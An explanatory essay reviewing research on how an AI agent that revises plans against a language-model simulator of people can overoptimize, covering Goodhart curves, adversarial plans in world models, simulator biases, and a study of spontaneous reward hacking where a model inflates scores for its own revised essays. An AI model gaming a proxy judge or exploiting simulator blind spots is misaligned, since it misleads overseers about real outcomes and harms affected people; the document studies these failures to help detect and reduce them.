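They compared two kinds of optimization. One was best-of-n sampling, which is the same as best-of-K selection. The other was reinforcement learning, which changes the chatbot's weights so that it produces high-scoring responses more often. To measure how far optimization had gone, they used the KL divergence between the optimized chatbot's responses and the original's. This is zero if the chatbot responds exactly as before, and it grows as the chatbot concentrates on responses that the original rarely gave. For best-of-n sampling, the researchers used the formula

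KL = log n − (n − 1)/n,

where log is the natural logarithm. Ten samples give a KL divergence of 1.4, a thousand give 5.9, and 60,000 give 10. Strictly, this is an upper bound, as *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves. An agent that keeps producing the same notice doesn't move at all, however many copies it compares.

With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score followed the curves

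best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d).

Gao and colleagues chose these curves because they fitted the data, and did not derive them from theory. In both, α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly it bends back down. The researchers chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

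Suppose the best-of-n curve has α = 1 and β = 0.25, values chosen here for easy arithmetic. Then R = d(1 − 0.25d), which reaches its maximum of 1 at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4, or about 150 samples. The peak is broad, so an agent that stops early loses little. Sixteen samples give 90% of the maximum gain, 1,000 give 95%, and 60,000 give 66%. The gain falls to zero at d = 4, or about 24 million samples.

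Gao and colleagues link the two coefficients to forms of Goodhart's law. They interpret the gap between the initial slopes of the proxy and gold scores as regressional Goodhart. Independent, normally distributed noise could not make the gold score fall, so they attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, the proxy may keep giving longer answers higher scores even after the extra length stops helping. Larger proxies had a smaller β, and more training data also led to higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies hardly did better than chance.

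A larger chatbot overoptimized about as much as a smaller one. The 6-billion-parameter model started with better responses than the 1.2-billion-parameter model and gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. A more capable plan writer might therefore not exploit a given simulator any sooner, although two model sizes from 2022 are thin evidence for this. Gao and colleagues expected no adversarial Goodhart in their results because their models were too weak for it, and they warned that their curves might not hold for more capable systems.

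In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show that if the error has light tails, relaxing the limit on KL divergence lets the real value of the responses rise without bound. If it has heavy tails, some chatbots can reach an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the original. The reward models they measured looked light-tailed, but as Majka and El-Mhamdi point out, the analysis assumes that the error is independent of the goal. A reward model that overrates long answers more as they get worse would violate that assumption, so light tails do not rule out the fall that Gao and colleagues observed.

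The experiment shows how one model's scores diverge from another's, because the gold model was not a person. It also leaves out the difference between what people approve of and what they would approve of if they were informed, since human judges may pick a response that only appears to be what they want.

### How much search the data can support

Gao and colleagues varied the amount of training data but found no clean law for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If a proxy has learned from M comparisons and the KL divergence may not exceed K, the achievable gain is roughly proportional to

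√min(log M, K).

The theory treats optimization as using noisy comparisons to choose among options whose values are normally distributed. Raising K allows further gains while K is below log M. Once K passes log M, more search does not help, because the comparisons do not contain enough information to identify better options. This limit applies to any way of using the data, so a better reward model could not overcome it.

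The researchers trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a gold model with 70 billion parameters. For each amount of data, they tried values of n up to 8,192 and recorded the highest gold score. With noise-free labels, the square root of log M explained 97% to 99% of the variation in these peaks. For the smallest proxy, log M without the square root fitted nearly as well, so the data support very slow growth more firmly than they support the exact formula.

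The 2026 law changes how someone should set a search budget. Under the 2022 curves, researchers have to fit coefficients separately for each proxy to find the best stopping point. Under the 2026 law, that point depends on how much evidence about people's preferences the proxy has learned from, and it grows slowly as the evidence increases. By the simple formula, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the achievable gain by only about 40%. This suggests that a few more records of how tenants really responded could help a manager's agent more than hundreds of extra drafts, although no one has tested the law on a reaction simulator.

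### Plans that become adversarial examples

The reward-model experiments average over many prompts, whereas Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, follow individual searches step by step. Their setting is also closer to plan revision. An agent has a world model, a neural network that predicts what the agent will observe after a series of actions. The agent searches for the actions whose predicted result is closest to a goal, and the world model's weights stay fixed during the search.

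The standard planner draws 300 candidate action sequences and keeps the 30 whose predicted results are closest to the goal. It then draws the next 300 from a distribution fitted to those 30, and repeats this for 30 iterations. A predicted result close to the goal is like high predicted approval. The researchers executed the current plan after every iteration to see whether it worked.

On a task called Wall, in which the agent must move through a door between two rooms, the planner's success rate over 148 problems rose to 0.56 after 11 iterations. It then fell to 0.39 after 30 iterations and 0.28 after 60, while the plans' predicted scores kept improving. The final plan at 30 iterations failed on 52% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. Tian and colleagues call these failed plans adversarial, by analogy with images optimized until a classifier mislabels them.

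The plans got worse because the planner used up most of the real differences between candidates and then chose largely on model error. At iteration 10, about 85% of a difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their true costs. By iteration 20, only 44% did, and the rest was model error.

On Wall, the researchers traced the errors to a fault in the training data. The images showed the agent moving two units for each unit of action, but the recorded positions showed it moving only one. The model learned both, so it predicted only half the change in position that an action would actually cause. Adversarial plans exploited this with actions that were too large. Following the predicted cost led the planner to these actions, although it had no information about the fault and the model's ordinary validation results hadn't revealed it.

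The model's own scores could not identify the failed plans. Tian and colleagues measured how well each score separated plans that failed from plans that still worked, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Predicted cost scored 0.51 on Wall. The distance between the predicted result and the nearest training example scored 0.47, because the model predicted realistic outcomes for plans that went wrong. Even the best scores, which also used the actions, reached only 0.63. The equivalent for a manager's agent would be using the simulator's own confidence score to check its 95% figure. If the error lies in the prediction itself, that score may be just as high for a bad notice as for a good one.

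The researchers' remedy, the round-trip check, uses information that the search had not optimized. A small separate network estimates which actions would lead from one predicted state to the next. If the estimate differs from the actions in the plan, the planner penalizes the plan. The table compares this check with the alternatives on Wall.

| Method | Success of the final plan |
|---|---|
| Standard planner, 30 iterations | 0.39 |
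| Standard planner, 60 iterations | 0.28 |
| Three times as many candidates | 0.45 |
| Actions kept within the range of the training data | 0.52 |
| Standard planner stopped at its best iteration | 0.56 |
| Penalty for disagreement among five predictors | 0.61 |
| Round-trip check | 0.76 |
| World model retrained on corrected positions | 0.82 |

Stopping early recovered what the longer search had lost, but the round-trip check did better because it also steered the planner towards plans it would otherwise have missed. The check depends on the fact that, in these tasks, two consecutive states determine the total movement between them, so the small network has a definite answer to recover. For the hot-water notice, an agent could show another model the simulated tenants' replies and ask it what the notice had said. If the replies suited an outage of an hour or two, the simulator had probably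 misread "brief interruption". But many different notices could produce the same polite acceptance, so this version of the check would catch fewer errors.

Tian and colleagues found overoptimization in seven of the thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner they tested. In those seven, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six it failed on at most 8%, and in two of those it failed on none. The round-trip check brought no significant gain in these six, and in one of them success dropped from 0.67 to 0.52. The researchers therefore recommend that, before trying to repair a planner, people measure how often it loses solutions it had already found.

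Replanning also made a large difference. When the agent could carry out a plan, observe the result and plan again, the standard planner scored 0.88 on Wall, almost the same as its 0.89 with the check. Each search in that test stopped after 10 iterations, before the plans began to get worse. An agent that has already sent a notice to 200 tenants has much less chance to recover.

### When a model is exploitable in principle

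*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a formal definition of the weakness that such searches exploit. The paper compares policies, which are rules for choosing an action in each situation. Let J(π) be the total reward that policy π can expect in reality, and Ĵ(π) the total that a world model predicts for it. The model is exploitable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

J(π) > J(π′) and Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π).

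A simulator is exploitable in this sense if it ranks at least one pair of notices in the wrong order, however large or small its errors are. One that overrates every notice by 20 points is inaccurate but not exploitable, because the order stays the same. Even a very accurate simulator is exploitable if it swaps two notices that are nearly equal.

The main theorem concerns large sets of policies, such as a set that contains some policy along with every small variation on it. Suppose that, on such a set, the world model and reality each rank some policies above others, but their orderings differ. Then the model is exploitable, meaning that it ranks at least one pair of policies in the opposite order from reality. In general, two orderings can differ only in their ties, with one ranking π above π′ and the other treating them as equal, but the theorem rules this out for these sets.

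A simulator can misrank some plans without the search finding a reversal that matters. The misranked pair might be two terrible notices, with true approval of 21% and 20%, neither of which the agent would send. The search does harm only if it ends on a plan that the simulator ranks above a better one the agent could have chosen. The paper extends the theorem to sets containing only near-optimal policies, so some reversals exist even among the best options. But if two policies are both within a small distance of the best possible result, choosing the worse one lowers the result by no more than that distance. The six sound planners in Tian and colleagues' tests surely had imperfect world models, yet their searches mostly ended in plans that worked.

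The theorem also doesn't cover best-of-K selection, because ten drafts are a finite set. A simulator might rank all ten correctly. But for some finite sets, every imperfect model that distinguishes between the policies at all is exploitable, and the paper found no simple condition for telling safe sets from unsafe ones.

A more practical result limits how large a reversal can be. Let δ be the largest error in the model's probabilities for what happens next, and H the effective number of steps the agent looks ahead, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. The simulated gain and the real loss cannot both exceed about δH². With δ = 0.001 and ten steps, this limit is 0.1 out of a possible total of 10, or 1%. With a hundred steps, it is 10 out of 100, or 10%. An agent therefore has more room for a serious mistake when it simulates a notice, the tenants' replies, its own answers and the replies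 to those than when it simulates only the first reaction.

### How far the comparison with reward models holds

Like a reward model, a reaction simulator predicts a human response and guides a search. But the two differ in three ways that affect how much of the evidence above applies to the simulator.

An agent that revises a notice doesn't change the simulator's weights or its own, so the curve for reinforcement learning doesn't apply. The best-of-n curve could apply, since best-of-n sampling only selects among finished responses. The arguments about tails could too, since they concern selection of any kind. But the values of α and β don't carry over, because a proxy reward model learns from labelled responses by the chatbot it will later judge, while a general language model may never have learned how tenants respond to this agent's notices. Researchers would have to measure the curve again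 with real reactions.

Fixed weights also rule out one remedy, retraining the simulator. Gao and colleagues calculate that if developers retrain the reward model on fresh feedback at k points during reinforcement learning, the final gold score rises by βd log k, although regressional Goodhart remains. An agent could instead put tenants' past reactions into the simulator's prompt, but it isn't known whether this would have a similar effect. Fixed weights also mean that what the agent learns about the simulator's weaknesses while writing one notice doesn't carry over to the next, unless it keeps a record.

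A reaction simulator is also used on a single case, whereas the smooth reward-model curves are averages over many prompts, which can hide very different results. In the example with the empty promise, the average of 64% at 16 drafts combines a large chance of a notice that 66% of tenants accept with a small chance of one that only 40% accept. More search can still eventually do harm, but stopping at a point such as d = 2 doesn't guarantee a good result for any particular notice.

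A single case usually involves less search, too. Choosing the best of ten independent drafts gives a KL divergence of at most 1.4, well short of the peak in the worked example. An agent that stops there will probably encounter the optimizer's curse without overoptimization, unless the simulator has common blind spots. Tian and colleagues' planner also handled one case at a time with fixed weights, so neither feature prevents overoptimization. But it had examined about 3,300 candidates by the time its success rate peaked, and each iteration built on the previous one.

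The most important difference is that a reaction simulator can return written objections as well as a score. After a complaint like the nurse's about the missing hours, the agent can fix the problem in one revision, where random drafting might need dozens of attempts. Real improvements should therefore come sooner, and the harmful stage might too. The formula for KL divergence assumes independent samples, so the number of revisions cannot be substituted for n. When Gao and colleagues compared their two methods, best-of-n sampling stayed close to the original chatbot, with KL divergence growing roughly as log n. In reinforcement learning, where each step starts from the result of the last, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Ten successive revisions could likewise take a notice much further from an ordinary first draft than choosing the best of ten drafts would.

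Written objections also let the manager check the agent's revisions. A reward model's score of 0.8 comes without reasons, but the manager can compare the nurse's complaint with the revised notice and see whether the agent added the hours or merely wrote that "times will be kept to a minimum". This helps with the objections the simulator produces, but not with the ones it misses because of its blind spots.

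## What language-model simulators get wrong about people

An error that raises every plan's score equally doesn't change which plan scores highest. Errors that vary between plans mislead a search most, because an agent can raise its score by making the edits that the simulator overrates. Most studies of simulated people report their average optimism, but several also show which plans benefit from it.

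### Sales conversations with real outcomes

*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) compared simulated customers with real ones at the same point in the same conversation. The data came from 2,790 conversations between a language-model sales agent and parents using a Chinese matchmaking service for their adult children. Of these conversations, 793 ended in a payment. The parents were free to decide that they didn't want the product, unlike the human participants in most tests of simulated users, who play customers with goals assigned by the researchers.

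Chen took 374 of the conversations, about half of them with parents who eventually paid, and stopped each at up to three points (30%, 60% and 90% of the way through the parent's messages). At each point, a language model wrote the parent's next message from the conversation so far and a profile of the parent. Chen then used a second prompt to label both this message and the parent's real one as resisting, exploring, engaging, considering or deciding. Because both messages had the same history and the same labeller, any labelling error that depended only on the history cancelled out.

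Among parents who never paid, 25.1% of the real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of the simulated ones. Messages considering a purchase made up 21.9% of the real messages and 40.1% of the simulated ones, while messages deciding to buy made up 4.3% of both. The simulator therefore replaced some refusals with interest, without adding decisions to buy. In one case, the real parent wrote "Busy" and the simulated parent asked about the price.

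The simulator did better with parents who went on to pay. With the five stages numbered from 0 to 4, it placed non-buyers 0.40 of a stage too high on average and buyers only 0.09 too high. Chen calls the match for buyers almost exact, but simulated and real buyers were spread differently across the stages. Simulated buyers were considering a purchase in 46.6% of their messages, compared with 33.7% for real buyers. The gap in error between the two groups grew during the conversation, from 0.05 of a stage at the first point to 0.71 at the last, when real non-buyers were losing interest and real buyers had committed.

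Chen tried telling the simulator, in 200 conversations, that parents may be uninterested, impatient or unwilling to answer. The average error over all parents fell from +0.24 to −0.04. But the simulator now made all parents more resistant, so it placed buyers 0.19 too low, and the difference between the two groups hardly changed (0.29, compared with 0.30 before). The prompt increased refusals without improving the simulator's predictions of who would refuse. A manager who checked only the overall share of refusals would conclude that the prompt had worked.

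The result held when Chen used DeepSeek instead of Claude to play the parents, and also when DeepSeek did the labelling. But it comes from a single service, in a setting where people often refuse indirectly, and no human checked the labels.

Even if a simulator understated objections to every plan by the same proportion, it would make a search less reliable. Suppose 40% of tenants would object to one hot-water notice and 10% to another, but the simulator halves both figures, to 20% and 5%. It still ranks the notices correctly, but the gap between them shrinks from 30 points to 15, so a smaller error of another kind is enough to reverse the ranking.

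### Which sales tactics the simulator overrates

The error varied with what the agent had just done. Chen labelled the sales agent's preceding move in 595 of the comparisons.

| Agent's preceding move | Comparisons | Resisting, real → simulated | Considering, real → simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral question | 85 | 10.6% → 2.4% | 3.5% → 4.7% |
| Building rapport | 19 | 21.1% → 15.8% | 10.5% → 10.5% |
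| Sales pitch | 161 | 11.8% → 5.6% | 45.3% → 75.2% |
| Pushing to close the sale | 169 | 18.9% → 10.7% | 41.4% → 52.1% |
| Answering an objection | 94 | 31.9% → 29.8% | 26.6% → 43.6% |
| Reassurance | 67 | 40.3% → 29.9% | 13.4% → 14.9% |

After a pitch, simulated parents were considering a purchase 30 points more often than real parents. After a neutral question, they were doing so only 1 point more often. If an agent scored possible messages by the share of simulated parents who would consider buying, a pitch would start with an undeserved lead of about 29 points over a question. The agent would choose the pitch even in a case where the question would have done 20 points better with real parents. An agent that compares many drafts makes many such choices, and the error pushes all of them towards more selling. (Chen warns that an agent trained against such a simulator would learn the same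 habit.)

The simulator ranked the six moves correctly by the share of parents considering a purchase. Its error matters most when the real difference between moves is small. A pitch outperformed pushing for a sale by 4 points with real parents but by 23 points with simulated ones, so an agent relying on the simulator would think the pitch was clearly better when the two were nearly equal.

Chen concludes that the distortion occurs mainly after pressure tactics. The figures for considering mostly support this, but the figures for resisting don't. Simulated resistance was 8 points too low after both a push to close and a neutral question, and 10 points too low after reassurance. Because the sales agent chose its moves to suit the moment, the table can show where the simulator is wrong, but not what effect each tactic has on a customer.

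Simulated respondents made a similar error in a product research study, *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators* (2026). They read a description of a product concept and repeated its intended selling points as reasons to want the product, even when the real respondents they simulated had rejected those points. An agent revising the hot-water notice could exploit this error by adding a paragraph about the new boiler's efficiency. The simulated tenants might count that as a benefit, while the real tenants would still be concerned about going two days without a shower.

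### Cooperation, ratings and attention

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, measured how simulated users differ from real ones. They used τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles customers' requests to an airline or an online shop, and a language model normally plays the customer. They had 451 people play the customer and compared them with 31 simulators on the same 165 tasks, with the same agent.

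The simulated customers were easier to deal with. Of real customers' messages, 29% were short and 15% were polite, compared with 1% and 49% of GPT-4o's. Simulators also tended to give all their details at the start, and when the agent made a mistake, they more often suggested another approach than complained. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with real people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, completing 77.8% with the most favourable one.

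Simulated people who cooperate too readily can distort comparisons between plans, because some plans need more cooperation than others. Suppose one hot-water notice asks tenants to email their apartment number, reserve a shower slot at the gym and bring proof of address, while another gives every tenant a door code for the gym. Simulated tenants who supply every detail on request would find both easy. The simulator would then overrate the first notice more than the second, and the agent might send the first, which leaves more work to the tenants.

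The simulators also rated the agent too generously. After each conversation, people rated the agent on scales with three to five options. GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations, scoring the agent 1.1 steps higher than people did on human-likeness and 0.8 steps higher on willingness to use it again. It was slightly stricter than people on whether the agent had completed the task. This suggests that a simulator may inflate its answer to "would you be happy with this?" more than its answer to "did this solve your problem?", though the researchers examined only GPT-5.1 in this much detail.

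More capable models were not reliably better at imitating people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues combined behaviour, task outcomes and ratings into an index from 0 to 100, on which one group of people scored 92.7 when compared with another. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 66.0, below the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B at 69.5. Scores rose with general ability within OpenAI's GPT series, but not reliably in other families. These models are all older than today's best, so the result doesn't prove that the newest ones are as bad, but it is a reason to test a new model as a simulator before relying on it. In a small trial, a prompt based on the study's findings moved some of GPT-5 mini's habits closer to people's but lowered its index score from 70.9 to 64.6.

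Simulated people also take in more of what they read than real people do. In *KnowledgeGain* (2026), a study of what readers learn from science news, people answered 35% of the questions correctly and a language model answered 92%. Giving the model a range of reader personas lowered its score only to 90%. The researchers lowered it to 39% by limiting what the simulated reader could remember, allowing "I don't know" as an answer, and changing how they sampled its answers.

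This error depends heavily on how the agent writes. If a notice mentions the free gym showers in its sixth paragraph, a simulated tenant will probably take the offer into account, but many real tenants will have stopped reading. Each sentence the agent adds to answer a simulated objection makes the notice longer, which makes no difference to a simulated reader who remembers everything. The agent could end up with a notice that answers every complaint but is too long for most tenants to finish.

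### Whose reactions the simulator misses

A simulator's errors also depend on who is reacting. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria carry out 18 of τ-bench's shopping tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. They chose three tasks at each of six success rates with simulated users, from 0% to 100%, so the average success rate with simulated users was 50%.

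For white Americans who speak Standard American English, the agent's real success rate was 50.6%, almost the same as the simulated average. For Black Americans who speak African American Vernacular English, it was 39.4%, and for those aged 55 and over it was 33.4%. The researchers also measured the average gap between real and simulated success at each level of difficulty, ignoring its direction. The gap was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. Among people aged 18 to 34, it was 13.0 for speakers of Standard American English, 15.6 in Kenya, 17.6 in Nigeria and 18.9 in India. (Differences in the agent's success rate between countries were too small to be statistically significant.)

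Errors of this kind have little effect on the ranking of two plans that affect everyone in the same way, but plans often inconvenience different people. A manager's agent might consider shutting off the water in the morning, when older tenants are at home, or in the evening, when families bathe their children. If the simulator understates the objections of older tenants, the agent can raise predicted approval by choosing the morning. The search would then tend to move the inconvenience onto the group whose objections the simulator understates most.

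Simulated people are also too much alike. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation*, studied three months of activity by 200 users of Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform. They divided how much each person's behaviour varied over time by how much people differed from one another. The ratio was about 0.29 for real users and 0.7 to 0.87 for simulated ones, so the simulated users' behaviour overlapped heavily. In customer-service conversations, simulated users expressed strong negative emotion far less than real users did.

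A simulator that turns everyone into an average person will miss objections that only a minority of people have. Suppose 80% of tenants can easily manage two days without hot water, but the other 20% have a newborn or a medical condition and can't. A simulator with nearly identical tenants might predict that almost everyone will accept the outage. It would overrate this plan compared with one that causes every tenant a little trouble, because it would detect the minor, widespread complaint but miss the serious one.

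### Training a simulator on real behaviour

In the Kuaishou data, real users liked, shared, clicked or bought in fewer than 10% of cases, and simulators such as Gemini 3 Flash overestimated engagement by 40–60%. Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the eleven models, scored 44.6 out of 100 across all the prediction tasks. Three human annotators who saw the same records averaged only 56.1 on a sample, so its low score is partly due to the difficulty of the task.

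Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) showed in *OmniSimulator* that training can reduce this error. They first found that reasoning before answering did not improve Qwen3-8B's predictions, which scored 30.8 with or without it. The model's reasoning tended to consist of generic justifications for a guess.

They then had a larger model explain users' behaviour in five fixed steps: who the user is, what state their recent activity suggests, whether the content suits that state, whether the decision is deliberate or random, and what the user will do. For yes-or-no actions, the larger model had to predict the outcome without seeing it. They kept only explanations that led to the right answer, and trained the small model on 9,881 of them, taken from 200 users outside the benchmark.

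The small model's average score rose from 30.8 to 41.4, slightly above Claude Sonnet 4.5's. It also predicted fewer positive actions. The largest gain was on advertisements, where its score rose from 23.0 to 41.0 on a measure that penalizes both false alarms and missed responses. Training on the answers without the explanations raised the average only to 31.6.

This is more encouraging than Chen's attempt to fix the sales simulator with a prompt, since the trained model got better at predicting who would respond and didn't just predict fewer responses overall. But it was trained on data from one platform and tested on data from the same three months. To train a similar model, a property manager would need records of how tenants had responded to many earlier notices, including the tenants who ignored them. And records of ordinary videos and advertisements contain few examples of the unusual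 plans that a long search can produce.

### Predicting the winners of real experiments

Simulators can nevertheless predict some real choices well. Benomar, Łajewska and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation*, tested one on 40 experiments in which an online shop had shown different designs to different customers. The Amazon researchers built 935 personas from anonymized records of shoppers' behaviour and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate the designs as each persona. The simulation picked the winner in 75% of the 20 experiments that measured clicks and 80% of the 20 that measured subscriptions.

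This worked only when each persona saw both designs side by side. When a persona rated one design at a time, accuracy was 40% for clicks and 45% for subscriptions, no better than chance. Benomar and colleagues suggest that seeing both designs gives the model a reference point, and that general optimism cancels out when it inflates both ratings. This is a reason for the manager's agent to compare notices in pairs, as Liu and colleagues did in their messaging study, rather than score each one alone and revise it until it reaches 90%.

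When the personas included only demographic details such as age and income, accuracy on subscriptions fell to 30%, compared with 65% with no persona at all. This may explain why Maiorano's panel of demographic personas did worse than a single generic reader at picking headlines. Knowing that a tenant is a 40-year-old nurse may help less than knowing how that tenant responded to the last three notices. Personas built from a public set of purchase records did about as well as those built from the shop's own data, so useful records don't have to be private.

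These results are evidence that a simulator can guide a choice between plans, but they come from favourable conditions. The researchers started with more than 90 experiments and dropped those without a clear enough outcome. Each of these accuracy figures is based on 20 experiments, so its standard error is about 10 points. Accuracy also depended on the model. Over all 40 experiments, Sonnet reached 78% with paired ratings and the more capable Claude Opus 4.5 reached 60%, though Opus reached 75% when it chose directly between the two designs.

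In further tests on public ratings of books, jokes and films, accuracy rose with the real difference between the two items, and Benomar and colleagues trust the method least when that difference is close to zero. Late in a search, most edits are small and most comparisons are between nearly equal options. Simulators also misjudge the size of effects. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026) cites one study in which simulated readers overstated the effect of rewriting a headline, and another in which raw model outputs recovered only 39% of the effect in Upworthy's experiments.

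### From ordinary plans to optimized ones

The simulator's accuracy at comparing pairs of the shop's designs does not carry over to the pairs of drafts an agent compares near the end of a search. The agent kept both of those drafts because the simulator rated them highly, whereas the shop's designs were not chosen for the experiments on that basis.

If predicted and actual approval are normally distributed with correlation ρ, the simulator picks the better of two random plans with probability

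½ + arcsin(ρ)/π.

In the earlier example with 16 notices, the simulator's error varied as much as actual approval did. That gives ρ = 0.71 and an accuracy of exactly 75%, the same as in the click experiments. Yet this simulator predicted 72% approval for a notice that only 66% of tenants would accept. Its accuracy also falls as the search proceeds, because the search eliminates the easy comparisons first. It would pick the better of the two highest-scoring notices only a little over 60% of the time.

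The difference is larger when the blind spot is rare. If one draft in 200 contains the empty promise of compensation, the simulator's accuracy on random pairs falls only from 75% to about 74%, but an agent choosing from 256 drafts usually sends one that contains the promise.

Seshadri and colleagues' data show a mild version of this selection effect. Among tasks that the agent completed 60% of the time with simulated users, it succeeded only 39% of the time with Americans. Among tasks that it always failed in simulation, it succeeded 31% of the time with Americans. The researchers attribute these gaps to the simulator's miscalibration, but some of the difference is probably due to the optimizer's curse. They sorted the tasks by results from only five simulated runs, so the groups at the extremes would include tasks on which the agent had been lucky or unlucky.

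A better test of a simulator is to change the plan and check whether the reaction changes as it should. Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) did this in *SWE-WhatIf* with 89 recorded sessions between programmers and coding agents. They found actions that the real programmer had objected to, such as saving a change too early, then replayed each session with one agent instructed to repeat those actions and another instructed to avoid them. A good simulated programmer should make things easier for the second agent, so the researchers compared how much of the work each agent completed, adjusted for how many messages it needed from the user.

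The agent that avoided the unwelcome actions won 51% to 56% of comparisons with three existing types of simulator, not significantly better than chance. One of these simulators, which worked from a script of the real programmer's later messages, imitated recorded replies almost as well as the researchers' new simulator (51 against 53 out of 100 for single replies). But when an agent did something that wasn't in the recording, it mostly accepted it or told the agent to continue. The new simulator tracks what the programmer wanted and why they objected, and the agent that avoided the unwelcome actions won 66% of comparisons with it. A simulator can therefore reproduce old reactions well and still approve new plans by default, which is the error that an agent searching for new plans is most likely to exploit.

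Standard tests of simulators can miss this. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) planted ten faults in simulated users and checked whether three existing sets of tests scored the faulty versions lower. The tests detected five or six of the ten. None detected simulated users instructed to favour one agent, and their combined scores were higher for users instructed to approve broken work than for normal ones.

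The researchers' own set of tests detected all ten faults. But its population-level measures reliably detected one of them, approval of broken work, only when every simulated user had the fault. When half of the users had it, these measures did no better than chance, and the best older measure did only somewhat better. A manager's simulator might approve bad plans far less often than that, and a long enough search could still find the ones it approves.

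## When one model both writes the plan and simulates the reaction

A blind spot in the simulator causes harm only if it affects a plan the agent writes. This may happen more often when one language model both writes the notice and simulates the tenants, because the same mistaken idea about tenants can shape the draft and then raise its score. A mistake that the plan writer and the simulator both make on the same plan is a shared error.

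### Beliefs, wording and conversation

The plan and the simulated reaction may depend on the same false assumption about the audience. Suppose the model assumes that tenants read their email every day. The agent emails the hot-water notice two days before the outage, and the simulated tenants all read it in time to make plans. But a third of the real tenants don't see it until the hot water is already off.

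The planner and the simulator may also favor the same wording. The agent might open with "We sincerely appreciate your patience as we invest in your comfort", because the model often produces sentences like this and also scores them highly, even though the real tenants find it evasive.

The model may also write the plan and simulate the reaction in the same conversation, so its reasons for the plan can influence the simulated reaction. Suppose the manager tells the agent that the contractor is waiting for a valve and can't come sooner. The agent leaves this out of the notice, then simulates the tenants in the same conversation. The simulated tenants accept the two-day outage partly because the valve explains it. The real tenants see only the notice and ask why the repair takes so long.

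These errors need different remedies. A new conversation would keep any mention of the valve out of the simulator's input, but it wouldn't change the assumption about email or the preference for polite openings. Those come from the model's weights, the numbers set during training that stay fixed while the agent works. A different model might not have the same assumption or preference, but the mention of the valve would mislead it too if the agent passed along the whole conversation.

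### Essays revised by their own judge

Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, had one model revise essays to satisfy its own judgement, and had people check the results. They started with 23 personal essays that students had written for college applications. The model first acted as judge, giving each essay written feedback, scores from 1 to 10 for grammar, depth, detail and style, and an overall score. It then acted as author and rewrote the essay, and each essay went through five revisions. Some runs used GPT-3.5 in both roles and others used GPT-4, models that are now several generations old.

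Pan and colleagues hired 23 raters, all native English speakers with a background in the humanities. Three of them scored each version using the same criteria as the model, and no rater saw two versions from the same run. The researchers also used an "offline" judge to separate the effect of the revision process from the effect of using a language model as a judge. The "online" judge gave the feedback that guided the author. The offline judge was the same model with the same instructions, but it received one essay at a time, without the earlier conversation, and its scores didn't influence the revisions.

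With GPT-3.5, the online judge and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores. The online judge then scored the revised essays much higher than people did, and by the last revision the human scores were falling while the judge's stayed high. Both sets of scores kept rising only for grammar. In one published run, the first revision mostly reworded an essay about a school choral-speaking team and added no new events, yet the judge's score for detail rose from 5 to 8.

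The offline judge had the same weights as the online judge, but its scores stayed close to the human ones, so the weights alone didn't cause the online judge's inflated scores. If GPT-3.5 simply overrated its own prose, the offline judge should have overrated it too.

Pan and colleagues tested the role of context by varying how many previous rounds each role could see.

| Rounds the author saw | Rounds the judge saw | Judge's scores compared with people's |
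|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Clearly higher |
| 3 | 3 | Higher still |
| 1 | 3 | No significant gap |
| 3 | 1 | No significant gap |

They conclude that the problem is worse when author and judge have identical contexts, but it's hard to see why. An author that sees one round and a judge that sees three share as much material as two roles that each see one round, yet only the second pair showed a clear gap. The judge can't have raised its scores merely because it saw an essay revised on its own advice, since it saw at least one earlier round in every condition. With only 23 essays per condition, a gap could also exist without reaching statistical significance.

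The experiment doesn't rule out that sharing weights also has an effect. Pan and colleagues suggest that the author and the judge exploit the same shortcuts because they are the same model, but they never paired two different models, so they couldn't test this. The offline judge's scores also matched people's only on average, so it may have disagreed with them about individual essays.

GPT-4 also inflated the scores it gave its own revisions, but by less, and the human scores rose in the later rounds. Stronger models may be less prone to the problem, but two models are too few to establish a trend, and no one appears to have repeated the experiment with models from 2025 or 2026.

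### Newer evidence on shared context

Several newer studies keep the model fixed and change its input. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) gave 14 open-source models the same mistakes, such as "1 + 1 is 3", either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply. The models reached the right answer 64.5% less often when the mistake was in their own reply. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake removed most of this difference, so the models were already able to correct these mistakes.

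A new conversation helped much less with mistakes that the models had made on their own. When Tsui put errors that models had left uncorrected into the user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models may have lacked the knowledge to recognize many of the others. A model that wrongly assumes tenants read their email every day would probably still assume it in a new conversation.

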